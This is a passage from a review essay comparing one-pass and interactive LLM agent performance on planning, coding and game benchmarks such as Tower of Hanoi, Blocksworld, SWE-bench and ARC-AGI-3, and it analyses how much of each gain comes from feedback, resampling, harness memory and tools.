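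*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* provides some evidence about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model. The model received the current position, wrote a fixed number of moves, and then continued from the position it had reached. In ten trials per puzzle size, it solved small puzzles but consistently failed on those with about eight or more disks. The paper concludes that answer length cannot be the only cause of failure, since each answer here was short.

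This experiment tested the effect of shorter answers more than the effect of feedback, because a mistake ended the trial and the model had no chance to correct it. The experiment also had no one-pass version with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For comparison, it used success rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, estimated by eye from Shojaee and colleagues' published graphs.

In a second version, two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns and had to infer the position from each other's latest moves. The pair began to struggle with only four disks. In most trials, they made no illegal moves but went back and forth endlessly. So the looping that Su and colleagues observed in ordinary models can also occur with a reasoning model, at least when it does not see the position directly.

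MAKER also asked for one move at a time and solved the puzzle with 20 disks, but it had a strategy in its prompt, hardly any history and voting on each move. Su and colleagues' agents had the full history and no strategy beyond an instruction to keep moving until they reached the goal. Asking for one move at a time is therefore not harmful in itself. The agents probably did poorly because they had no reliable way to choose among three legal moves and because the record of their own detours made repeating them more likely.

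### River Crossing with a Python interpreter

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argue that models fail in one-pass tests because they have no tools, which they call an "agentic gap". They tested models on the River Crossing puzzle with and without the option to write and run Python programs.

Without Python, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, failed on every non-trivial case tested, including one with five pairs and a boat for three. In some conversations it declared solvable puzzles logically impossible. With Python, it solved the five-pair case and one with 20 pairs and a boat for four. On the larger puzzle its first method was wrong, but it found the error by running its own simulation and switched to a method that worked.

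GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also had Python and solved the puzzles with up to five pairs. With 20 pairs, it wrote a program based on a faulty method, did not check the result and submitted an invalid solution. Khan and colleagues conclude that a tool helps only if the model uses it both to do the work and to check it.

Their paper relies on a few published chat conversations and gives no success rates. On the smaller puzzles, both models wrote a breadth-first search, which tries all sequences of moves in order of length, so the program found the solution as well as providing feedback. Comparing these results with one-pass answers therefore measures the combined effect of feedback and access to a search program.

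The most impressive example, o4-mini solving a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs using Python, is less difficult than it looks and does not show that a model needs tools for a puzzle of this size. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, using text alone. Its hardest case was five pairs with a boat for three, which has very few solutions. That case is better evidence of a gap between results with and without tools, but the difference there came from the computer's exhaustive search.

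### The results side by side

The table includes Wang and colleagues' robot experiment, with success rates averaged over its four tasks and three models. "Reasoning" means written thoughts between actions.

| Study and model | Tasks | Feedback | Limits | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues, GPT-4o | 260 small planning problems | Confirmation or reason for refusal; state on request | Twice the steps in a planner's plan | 38%; 48% with reasoning | 67%; 75% with reasoning |
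| Same study | 675 competition problems | Same | Same | 10% with reasoning | 27% with reasoning |
| Same study | Blocksworld with meaningless names | Same | Same | 0% | 0% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-4o | 100 cooking problems without delays | New state and allowed actions | 1.5 times the minimum steps | 4%; 14% with reasoning | 47% with reasoning |
| Same study | 100 cooking problems with delays | Same | Same | 1%; 1% with reasoning | 11% with reasoning |
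| Göbel and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 102 Blocksworld problems | New state; allowed actions on request | Three minutes, with retries in both versions | 64% | 67% |
| Su and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 | Tower of Hanoi, up to 8 disks | New position; illegal moves blocked | No repeated runs | Failed on larger puzzles | Failed on smaller puzzles |
| *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tower of Hanoi, 3 to 10 disks | Position after each group of moves | First error ended the trial | Not tested with this model | Failed from about 8 disks |
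| Khan and colleagues, o4-mini | River Crossing | Output of the model's own programs | A few conversations | Failed with 5 pairs | Solved 5 and 20 pairs |
| Wang and colleagues, three smaller models | Moving objects with a robot arm | State after a failed action | One new plan | 25% | 40% |

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Retries in the baseline explain much of the contrast between the experiments with GPT-4o and the one with Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test by Stein and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 3 of 35 Blocksworld competition problems when it wrote one plan with thoughts, and 22 when it acted step by step. Haiku 4.5 solved at most 31% of its problems on the first attempt and 67% step by step. Both models did much better as agents than in one pass. The difference almost vanished for Haiku 4.5 only because Göbel and colleagues let the direct version try again. The experiments with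 GPT-4o did not allow it the same number of attempts, so they do not show how much of its gain would have remained.

The feedback also differed in content. GPT-4o received reasons for refusals in the planning problems and a list of allowed actions in the kitchen, both of which narrow down what to do next. Neither would have given the model much information in Tower of Hanoi, where most wrong moves are legal. These differences fit the overall pattern of results, but none of these experiments varied the feedback while keeping the model and tasks the same.

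Göbel and colleagues offer a different explanation for their small gain. Their simulator indicated whether an action was possible but not whether it brought the goal closer, so the model had to judge its own progress. They contrast this with programming, where a failed test gives an agent an objective sign that something is wrong. The surrenders partly support this explanation, because the model misjudged its chances of success even when it could see every state.

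The simulator used by Stein and colleagues did not measure progress either, yet GPT-4o benefited greatly from it. Feedback can therefore help even without a progress signal. The lack of one may matter more on long problems, where an agent can make many allowed moves in the wrong direction. Göbel and colleagues propose adding an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal to each reply, which would test their explanation directly.

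Memorised solutions could also reduce the apparent value of feedback, because a model that already knows the answer does not need any. Göbel and colleagues suspect this in Blocksworld. On the 49 problems that all their methods solved, Haiku 4.5 wrote plans of similar length with and without feedback. Its plans were often shorter than those of a conventional planner that used its remaining time to improve its plans. On problems 40 to 50, for example, the average was about 78 actions in both versions and 93 for the planner. Göbel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model either recalls a nearly optimal solution or has none. But a model that applies a sensible general method would also write short plans. They acknowledge that they could not distinguish recall from such a method, because they did not disguise the names or use an unfamiliar domain.

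Su and colleagues suggest that memorisation helped models on the one-pass version of Tower of Hanoi in particular. Solutions for small numbers of disks are widely published, and a model can recite one. In the interactive version, it has to choose each move from the current position, and after one unusual move that position may no longer match the memorised sequence. If this is correct, a one-pass test can overestimate an agent's ability on familiar puzzles. Su and colleagues did not test the idea on an altered puzzle with no published solution.

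The gain also depends on the model's initial ability. Three of the four models in the kitchen test gained little or did worse with feedback, and GPT-4o gained nothing in Blocksworld with meaningless names. These models may not have understood the task or the feedback well enough to use it. A model that solves nearly every problem in one pass, meanwhile, has almost no room to improve. Feedback therefore probably helps most when a model understands the task but still makes frequent mistakes in carrying it out.

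None of these experiments used a frontier model from 2026. Göbel and colleagues chose Haiku 4.5 to limit costs and explicitly do not claim that their results apply to frontier models. Corrêa and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only in one pass. The model's one-pass scores limit how much feedback could add on the same problems. Feedback could add nothing in Spanner, where the model solved every problem, and at most 67 percentage points in Sokoban.

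## How much of the gain is due to extra attempts, hints and computation

An agent that beats a one-pass plan has usually received more than feedback. Turning a one-pass test into an interactive one changes several things at once:

- The model gets more attempts.
- It reads and writes more text. *PDDLCoder* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model writes planning files and corrects them, using between 10 and 102 model calls in total.
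- Error messages can repeat the rules. Each reason for refusal in the experiment by Stein and colleagues restated a precondition, and a retry prompt in *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (2025) prints the complete Blocksworld rules next to the validator's verdict.
- The simulator keeps track of the state, so the model no longer has to.
- The software announces when the model has reached the goal.
- Sometimes the model can use code. In *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025), it writes Python programs that solve planning problems and debugs them after seeing the results of a run.

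### Five tries at a 30% problem

Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time in one try. Five independent tries all fail with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so at least one succeeds 83% of the time. If a validator picks out the correct plan, the score rises from 30% to 83% even though the model gets no information about what was wrong with its answers. An agent with five rounds of feedback therefore has to beat 83% to show that the content of the feedback helped.

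The calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model. If the model always solves the same 30% of problems and never solves the rest, resampling adds nothing. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases, so researchers have to measure the resampling baseline rather than calculate it from the one-pass score.

### GPT-4 and a sound validator

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati ran this baseline in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They used GPT-4, so the results are now history, but the design is still useful. They set 100 problems of each of four kinds: Blocksworld, Blocksworld with disguised names, graph colouring (colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match) and the Game of 24 (combine four numbers to make 24). In the versions with feedback, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds and saw all its earlier answers. The table gives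 the percentage solved:

| Method | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40 | 4 | 16 | 5 |
| GPT-4 checks and criticises its own answers | 55 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Validator says only that the answer is wrong | 60 | 10 | 38 | 36 |
| Validator names the first error | 87 | 8 | 37 | 38 |
| 15 fresh answers, validator picks a correct one | 68 | 9 | 40 | 28 |
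| 25 fresh answers, validator picks a correct one | 72 | 14 | 44 | 42 |
| Most common of 15 fresh answers, no validator | 42 | 4 | 14 | 6 |

In three of the four columns, sampling fresh answers worked about as well as giving detailed feedback, and sampling 25 worked better. Each fresh attempt also took less computation, because the prompt did not grow with each round. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having enough guesses and a sound validator.

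Ordinary Blocksworld fits that conclusion less well. Resampling raised the score from 40% to 68%, while naming the first error raised it to 87%, and the difference between the two is too large to be due to chance. Extra attempts therefore account for about three fifths of the 47-point gain. The rest seems to come from being told why a plan failed, because showing old plans marked only as wrong gave a score of 60%.

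The last row shows that extra attempts help very little without a validator. GPT-4 could not replace the validator. In graph colouring it rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so checking its own work lowered its score.

The Blocksworld figures also show that some problems are much harder than others. If every problem had the same 40% chance of success on each try, 15 tries would solve practically all of them, but they solved only 68%.

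Extra attempts explained even more of the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose direct version could retry in the experiment by Göbel and colleagues.

### Repairing code or writing it again

Programming offers a similar choice, since a model can correct a faulty program or write a new one. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two at equal budgets, counting every program the model wrote. The models it tested, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama, are long out of date.

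The result depended on how the budget was split between first drafts and repairs. When GPT-4 wrote ten first drafts for each of 300 programming problems and tried to repair each failed draft once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of writing 20 programs from scratch. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, the rate was only 0.97 times that of writing 22 programs from scratch. A larger set of drafts is more likely to contain one that is nearly right, while ten repairs of a bad draft are mostly wasted.

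Olausson and colleagues suspected that the models were bad at explaining their own errors, and tested this with 16 human programmers. GPT-4 tried to repair 40 faulty programs using either its own explanation of the error or a human one. It succeeded 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% with the human ones. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the humans. Good feedback thus helped a lot, but GPT-4 could not produce enough of it from an error message and its own program.

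### Newer models

Tests from 2026 have not settled whether repairing a failed answer works better than generating a new one. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) gave small code models up to eight attempts. Fresh answers did best for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and about as well as the best alternative at 7 billion. Real error reports were no more useful than placebo feedback. Showing the two smaller models their own failed programs lowered their success rates by six to seven percentage points.

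*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) is the most careful study so far to separate the causes of the gain. It tested models on mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. For each problem, Li and Li used the same failed proof throughout, varied what the prompt contained, and let the model make four separate attempts with each prompt. They counted a problem as solved if any of the four attempts worked. They tested Qwen3.6-27B, a general model, with its reasoning mode off, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which specialises in proofs.

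| Added to the theorem and an instruction to prove it correctly | Qwen (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Notice that an earlier attempt failed | 33 | 35 |
| Notice and error message | 41 | 30 |
| Notice and the model's failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Notice, failed proof and error message | 40 | 12 |
| Notice, failed proof and a similar error message from another problem | 27 | 12 |
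| Notice and a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

The correct error message helped Qwen a great deal once the failed proof was in the prompt, and a message from the wrong problem helped much less. Yet the full repair prompt led to no more solved problems than the plain instruction. The feedback mainly offset the harm done by showing the failed proof, which both models tended to copy. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced it exactly in 60.8% of its answers, but in only 1.6% when the prompt contained a failed proof of another theorem.

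Repair did not beat fresh attempts in longer runs either. With up to 64 attempts on 11 problems, Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when given a history of failed proofs and errors, compared with an estimated 62.8% for fresh attempts. With so few problems, this difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover's figures were 24.5% and 75.3%, a much clearer difference.

These findings may not carry over to planning agents. For 17 of the 22 additional problems that Qwen solved thanks to error messages, the failed proof was written in an outdated version of Lean, an unusually easy error to point out. A failed proof is also easy to throw away, whereas an agent halfway through a task may have finished half the work. In the robot experiment by Wang and colleagues, agents did better when they saw their previous plan and a record of which actions had succeeded. Li and Li also cite a 2026 theorem-proving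 agent that did better with repeated refinement than with fresh attempts. That agent combined frontier models with a library search and a way of managing its history.

The results in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) are more favourable to repair. Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted two sets of fairly easy programming problems, with up to four repairs after the first attempt. Their success rates rose by 5 to 17 percentage points on one set and 16 to 30 on the other. Arimbur also found that the advantage of repair over resampling grows with the model's ability.

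Some of these gains have little to do with learning from mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 73.2% to 90.2% on the first set, but Arimbur attributes its low starting score partly to reasoning text that prevented the software from extracting the program. The error messages also came from the same tests used to score the programs, so a message that quotes a failed test can reveal part of the expected answer.

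In another experiment, the detail of the feedback mattered even though the model could retry either way. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) tested how well models plan for machines with several software-controlled parts. With full feedback, GPT-5 succeeded 87.9% of the time and two other models 76.4% and 81.4%. The strategy that reported only that an error had occurred ranked third of four, although it sent feedback to the same stages of the process.

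Resampling is therefore a strong alternative to feedback for small models and for any model that tends to copy its failed answer. Results for stronger models tend to favour informative feedback, but they come from easy programming problems and from systems with extra tools. It is still unknown how much of a frontier model's gain in planning would remain after subtracting the gain from resampling.

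### Worked examples in ReAct

An agent's prompt can also contain hints before the agent has taken any action. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati examined these in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. AlfWorld, the simulated household, has six kinds of task, such as heating an object or putting two objects somewhere. The usual ReAct prompt contains two solved examples of the same kind as the task at hand. Verma and colleagues changed the examples and left the interaction with the simulator as it was. The table gives success rates in percent:

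| Model | Both examples of the same kind | One of another kind | Both of another kind | Same examples, thoughts moved to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 28.3 | 1.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 17.9 | 5.2 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 16.6 | 0 | 43.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 60 | 6.6 | 50 |

When both examples came from another kind of task, all four models failed almost completely, even though the possible actions and the simulator's replies were unchanged. Feedback alone was therefore not enough for them. A single matching example was often sufficient, however, and two of the models did no worse with one than with two. When object names were replaced with synonyms, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 1.6%, while GPT-3.5 Instruct improved slightly.

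In the last column, three of the four models did better with all the advice at the start, which supports the claim that ReAct's thoughts don't have to come between the actions. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may depend less on examples. A fair comparison with a one-pass test still has to give both versions the same examples.

### The cost of tokens and environment queries

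Two methods can make the same number of attempts but use different amounts of computation. In *Query-Efficient Planning with Language Models*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured token use on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems. A one-pass plan used 584 tokens on average. A ReAct agent used about 51,000, enough for about 87 one-pass plans, because it reread its growing history before every action.

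Somebody would have to check those 87 plans, so Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also count environment queries, each of which gets the result of one action from the simulator. A query takes almost no computation in Blocksworld, but in robotics it may require a long calculation of whether an arm can make a certain movement. Checking 87 plans of ten actions each could take 870 queries, compared with an average of 13 for the ReAct agent. Resampling uses few tokens but many queries, so the fair baseline depends on which of the two is scarce.

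With a limit of 20 queries per problem, ReAct solved 52% of the problems and Boomerang solved 78%. Boomerang writes a complete plan, runs it in the simulator until the first error, and then writes a new plan from the start. ReAct often got stuck repeating the same few moves, but Boomerang could escape such loops by starting again.

Better prompts improved results as much as feedback did in this experiment. After small changes to the wording, two one-pass versions beat ReAct by 12.3 and 14.8 percentage points without making any queries while planning. Comparing an agent with a carelessly worded one-pass prompt can therefore exaggerate the value of interaction.

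### Whether these advantages belong to the agent

A good reply to all of this is that if agents in use have extra attempts, hints and tools, then their success with them is the ability that matters, whether or not it deserves the name "planning". A company does not care whether its coding agent fixed a bug by understanding the error message or by writing the function five times and running the tests. Arimbur points out that programmers write a draft, run it and correct it, so a single-attempt score describes a way of working that hardly anybody uses. Even Stechly and colleagues, who doubt that language models can reason about plans, recommend letting them guess repeatedly while a sound validator checks the guesses, as LLM-Modulo does.

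The reply is right about what to measure, but it holds only where the agent has these advantages, and some are more common than others. Most agents can look at the current state, for example by opening a file or reading a web page. Far fewer have a validator that reliably recognises success, and without one the five tries in the example above do not produce 83%. An agent that negotiates a contract cannot send five versions and keep the best one. Examples that closely match the task are easy to supply for routine work but hard to supply for something new. Predicting whether a gain measured in a simulator will appear elsewhere therefore requires knowing which of the advantages produced it.

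### An experiment that would separate the causes

None of the experiments above separates all of these causes in planning tasks. One that did would give the same model the same problems and the same token budget, and switch four features on and off independently:

| Feature | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| State shown | "Done" after each allowed action | Full description of the new state |
| Reason for refusal | "Not allowed" | The unmet precondition |
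| Retries | The first refused action ends the run | The model can continue or start again |
| Goal signal | The model must decide when it has finished | The software stops the run at the goal |

This gives 16 combinations. In four of them, the reason for refusal comes too late to help because the run has ended, which leaves 12 different conditions. Two further baselines would measure how much attempts and computation help on their own. In one, the model writes fresh plans until a validator accepts one or the tokens run out. In the other, it uses the whole token budget for reasoning before it submits one plan.

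The features need to be tested in combination because how much one helps can depend on whether another is present. In Li and Li's experiment, the error message helped Qwen solve 22 more problems when the prompt also contained the failed proof, but only 8 more when it did not.

Every condition would need the same worked examples and statement of the rules, and no condition should allow the model to run code. A placebo condition could return reasons from a different problem. If these helped as much as the correct reasons, the model would not be using their content. *DeFAb* (2026) describes plans for a simpler comparison of this type on tasks other than planning, in which a model revises its first answer with or without feedback under the same limits on calls and output.

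The result also depends on which tokens count toward the budget. When Li and Li counted only the tokens that Qwen generated, repair and fresh attempts did equally well at 20,000 tokens. When they also counted the tokens Qwen read, repair trailed fresh attempts by about 26 percentage points at 200,000 tokens. The experiment should report both counts, along with the number of environment queries.

The experiment would also need more problems than most studies so far have used. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points near a 50% success rate takes roughly 400 problems per condition if each condition uses different ones, and usually fewer if all conditions share the same set. The problems should be hard enough that the model often fails in one pass, but not so hard that it fails with every kind of help. If showing the model the state raised success as much as all four features together,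 keeping track of the blocks would have been the main obstacle in the one-pass test. If having a validator check fresh plans did equally well, the model could already find a valid plan, but not reliably on the first try.

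## Tasks where the needed information appears only through action

In Blocksworld, a complete plan can be worked out before the first move, even if a model fails to find it. Many tasks that people give to agents don't allow this. Nobody can list the edits that will repair a program before reading it, or the moves that will win a game before learning its rules. Even the best planner would need a one-pass plan that covers every possibility or relies on luck.

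### A key in one of ten drawers

Suppose a key is in one of ten closed drawers, each equally likely. A robot can open a drawer to see what is inside, and take the key from an open one. If it must submit a fixed list of actions, it can do no better than open one drawer and take the key from it, which works one time in ten. A longer list does not help, because taking the key from an empty drawer is impossible, and one impossible action invalidates the whole plan.

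More lenient rules would allow a fixed plan that always works. If the robot is allowed to reach into an empty drawer and doing so has no effect, it can open all ten drawers and reach into each. Planning researchers call this a conformant plan. It needs no observations, but most of its actions are wasted.

A contingent plan has branches instead, such as "open drawer 1, take the key if it is there, and otherwise open drawer 2." An agent that looks and then decides would act the same way without writing out the branches first.

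| Approach | Actions planned in advance | Actions carried out | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan, one guess | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| Conformant plan (lenient rules only) | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Contingent plan | 20, in ten branches | 2 to 11, on average 6.5 | 100% |
| Agent that looks and decides | None | 2 to 11, on average 6.5 | 100% |

The agent cannot do better than the best contingent plan, which is a good policy written out in advance, but it has less planning to do. With five such cabinets, and a final step that depends on where all five keys were, a contingent plan has to cover 100,000 cases. The agent opens at most 50 drawers and deals with only one of those cases.

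A model could also write a short program, such as "open the drawers in order until the key appears". PlanBench and similar tests accept only a fixed list of actions, so part of the difficulty comes from their answer format. But even a program must cover in advance what the robot might find. If opening one drawer locks another and the model has no information about this, the program will not have a branch for it.

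The agent also needs a memory. Suppose the robot closes every drawer after looking inside. The room then looks as it did at the start, so a robot that acts only on what it currently sees will keep opening drawer 1. For this reason, Li and colleagues base an agent's policy on the whole history of observations. They use the term "partially observable Markov decision process" for an environment whose state the agent never sees directly.

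### The complexity of planning without full information

Theoretical results confirm that missing information makes planning harder. Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether an ordinary planning problem has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem description.

Haslum and Jonsson (1999) showed that deciding whether a conformant plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially. For plans with branches, Rintanen (2004) proved in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* that the general problem, in which actions may have several possible outcomes, is complete for doubly exponential time, so the running time can grow like 2^(2^n).

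The extra work comes from tracking sets of possible states instead of single states. Three blocks and a hand have 22 possible states, which form about 4.2 million non-empty sets (2^22 − 1).

These are worst cases, and problems like the ten drawers remain easy. An agent that must guarantee success in advance still faces the worst case. An agent that plans only for what it has seen so far saves computation but usually gives up that guarantee.

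### Databases and code repositories

The best-documented comparisons between a single answer and interaction come from programming, though the figures are now dated. In *InterCode*, Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer questions by writing SQL database queries, without giving them the table and column names in advance. GPT-4 answered 9.1% of the questions correctly in a single turn, and 73.7% when it had up to ten turns to run commands and read their output.

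This is close to the drawer problem, since a query with the wrong column name fails however well the model knows SQL. In another part of the benchmark, where the models wrote file system commands, GPT-4 improved only from 34.0% to 48.5%. Both gains include the benefit of extra attempts, because the software ended a run as soon as the answer was right.

SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. The model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. In the one-pass version, a search program selects files that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its changes in one answer. In *SWE-agent* (2024), largely the same group let the model search the repository, open and edit files, and run code. The share of problems solved rose from 1.3% to 12.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and from 3.8% to 10.5% for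 Claude 3 Opus.

The design of the tools explains part of the gain. On a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% in one pass, 11.0% with an ordinary command line and 18.0% with SWE-agent's commands, which were designed for language models. Access to the repository therefore added about eight percentage points, and better commands added another seven.

Missing files explain only some of the one-pass failures. When Jimenez and colleagues gave an older model, Claude 2, the files that the correct solution changes, its success rate rose only from 2.0% to 4.8%. A model writing in one pass still can't run its code and correct it.

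SWE-bench Verified, a later set of 500 human-checked problems, became the standard measure of coding agents. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, after an audit found tests that reject correct solutions and signs that models had been trained on some of the problems. These faults make recent scores hard to interpret, but they are unlikely to explain the ninefold difference in GPT-4 Turbo's results on the full benchmark, since both results came from the same problems and tests.

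### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a benchmark that withholds both the rules and the goal, whereas a model working in a code repository at least knows the programming language and the aim. The benchmark consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo action and the option to click on a cell, but isn't told what any of them do. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules that the player discovered earlier. The foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of ten people from the general public could finish it without having seen it before.

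The games have no randomness, so a fixed plan is enough once someone has discovered the rules. For example, the foundation published a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying recorded human moves.

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many levels a model completes and how few actions it uses. For each completed level, the software divides the number of actions a typical successful human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. A model that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Later levels count more than early ones, and a run ends after five times the human number of actions.

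At the release in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, with 0.50%. The record had risen to 30.2% by July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. It reached 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a task.)

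By 20 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. The list omits the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is in line with the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores probably come from similar conditions.

The same list includes scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of puzzles in which every puzzle shows examples of the rule and the model only has to apply it to a new case. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% there in July but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a smaller model from November, scored 81.7% and 2.6%. The two scales differ, and the harness probably lowered GPT-5.6's ARC-AGI-3 score. Still, a good result when the model was given all the information did not guarantee a good result when it had to find that information. A one-pass test can therefore overstate an agent's ability on tasks where it must act to get information.

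For GPT-6 Astra, learning the rules appears to have been harder than planning with them. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even successful models to need to explore far more than people. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a frontier model that understands a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a human.

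In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against its observations. The checking program is similar to Shakey's execution monitor, but here a mismatch can also show that the model has the rules wrong.

### What the model remembers between moves

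The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% comes largely from memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations (compaction).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

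OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra point to the same conclusion. The table shows some of ARC Prize's results at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
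| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. On this benchmark, keeping what the model had already worked out helped more than letting it think longer before each move. Where both harnesses solved a game at the same reasoning level, the Provider Adapter also used 49% fewer tokens.

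The same cause may explain why Astra, with the Standard harness, scored twice as high without reasoning as with a little. The harness carries the model's visible reply to the next turn but not its private reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the model may write its reasoning in the reply, where it is kept. ARC Prize does not offer this explanation, and nobody appears to have tested it.

These results are consistent with the earlier findings that a record of past mistakes can do harm and that MAKER could solve Tower of Hanoi with hardly any history, because the tasks differ. In Tower of Hanoi, the rules and the current position of the disks contain everything the player needs, so an older record can only distract. In ARC-AGI-3, the current screen may not show what a key does or what the goal is. The player learns this by acting, and loses it if the harness deletes the record.

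How much of the gain comes from the model is disputed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that fair comparisons require a standard setup without provider-specific settings. A harness can also contain human knowledge. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. Retained reasoning and compaction, by contrast, contain no advice about the games and also operate in ordinary products.

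The setup with memory is therefore more relevant for estimating what agents achieve in use, but a comparison between models has to use the same setup for both. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. These scores came from different harnesses, so the difference between them combined improvements in the model and in its memory. With the Standard harness for both, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%.

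### Constraints revealed by violations

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, an agent explores on its own initiative. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents on tasks where they learn of a requirement only after breaking it.

The benchmark has 307 household tasks, such as removing wrinkles from a suit. Each comes with hidden constraints of two kinds. A world constraint might be that there is no iron in the house. A user constraint might be that the person worries about tools that produce high heat. In the main version, a task has about 20 constraints of each kind. An interaction proceeds as follows:

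1. The model proposes a complete plan in words.
2. Language models check the plan against the hidden list.
3. A simulated user tells the model which constraints it has violated, and no others.
4. The model proposes a new plan.

The run ends when a plan violates no constraints or the turns run out. It also ends if the model twice in a row breaks no new constraints but still violates old ones, since it is then probably repeating itself. To count as a success, the final plan must also score at least 4 out of 5 from the language-model judges for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety.

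GPT-5 had the highest success rate of ten models, at 67.75%, followed by GPT-5-Mini at 61.89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 34.53% of tasks, although it found a plan that satisfied all the user's constraints on 91.21%. Most of its failures were plans that met these constraints but would not do the job well enough. The choice of effectiveness threshold may matter here, because Gemini's average score was 4.06, just above the threshold, compared with 4.57 for GPT-5.

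To test whether the models failed because they forgot earlier constraints, Liu and colleagues added a list of all the constraints revealed so far to every prompt. This typically raised the share of plans that satisfied the constraints by 5 to 15 percentage points, but it raised the success rate by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. Forgetting was therefore a small part of the problem, and the models mainly had trouble finding a good plan within the constraints already revealed.

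In another experiment, feedback on quality had a mixed effect. Models whose plans satisfied the constraints but failed on quality could revise them after learning which criteria they had missed. Success rose by around ten points, but the share of plans that satisfied the constraints fell by about 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open ones. The models broke requirements they had already met while fixing the fault described in the latest message.

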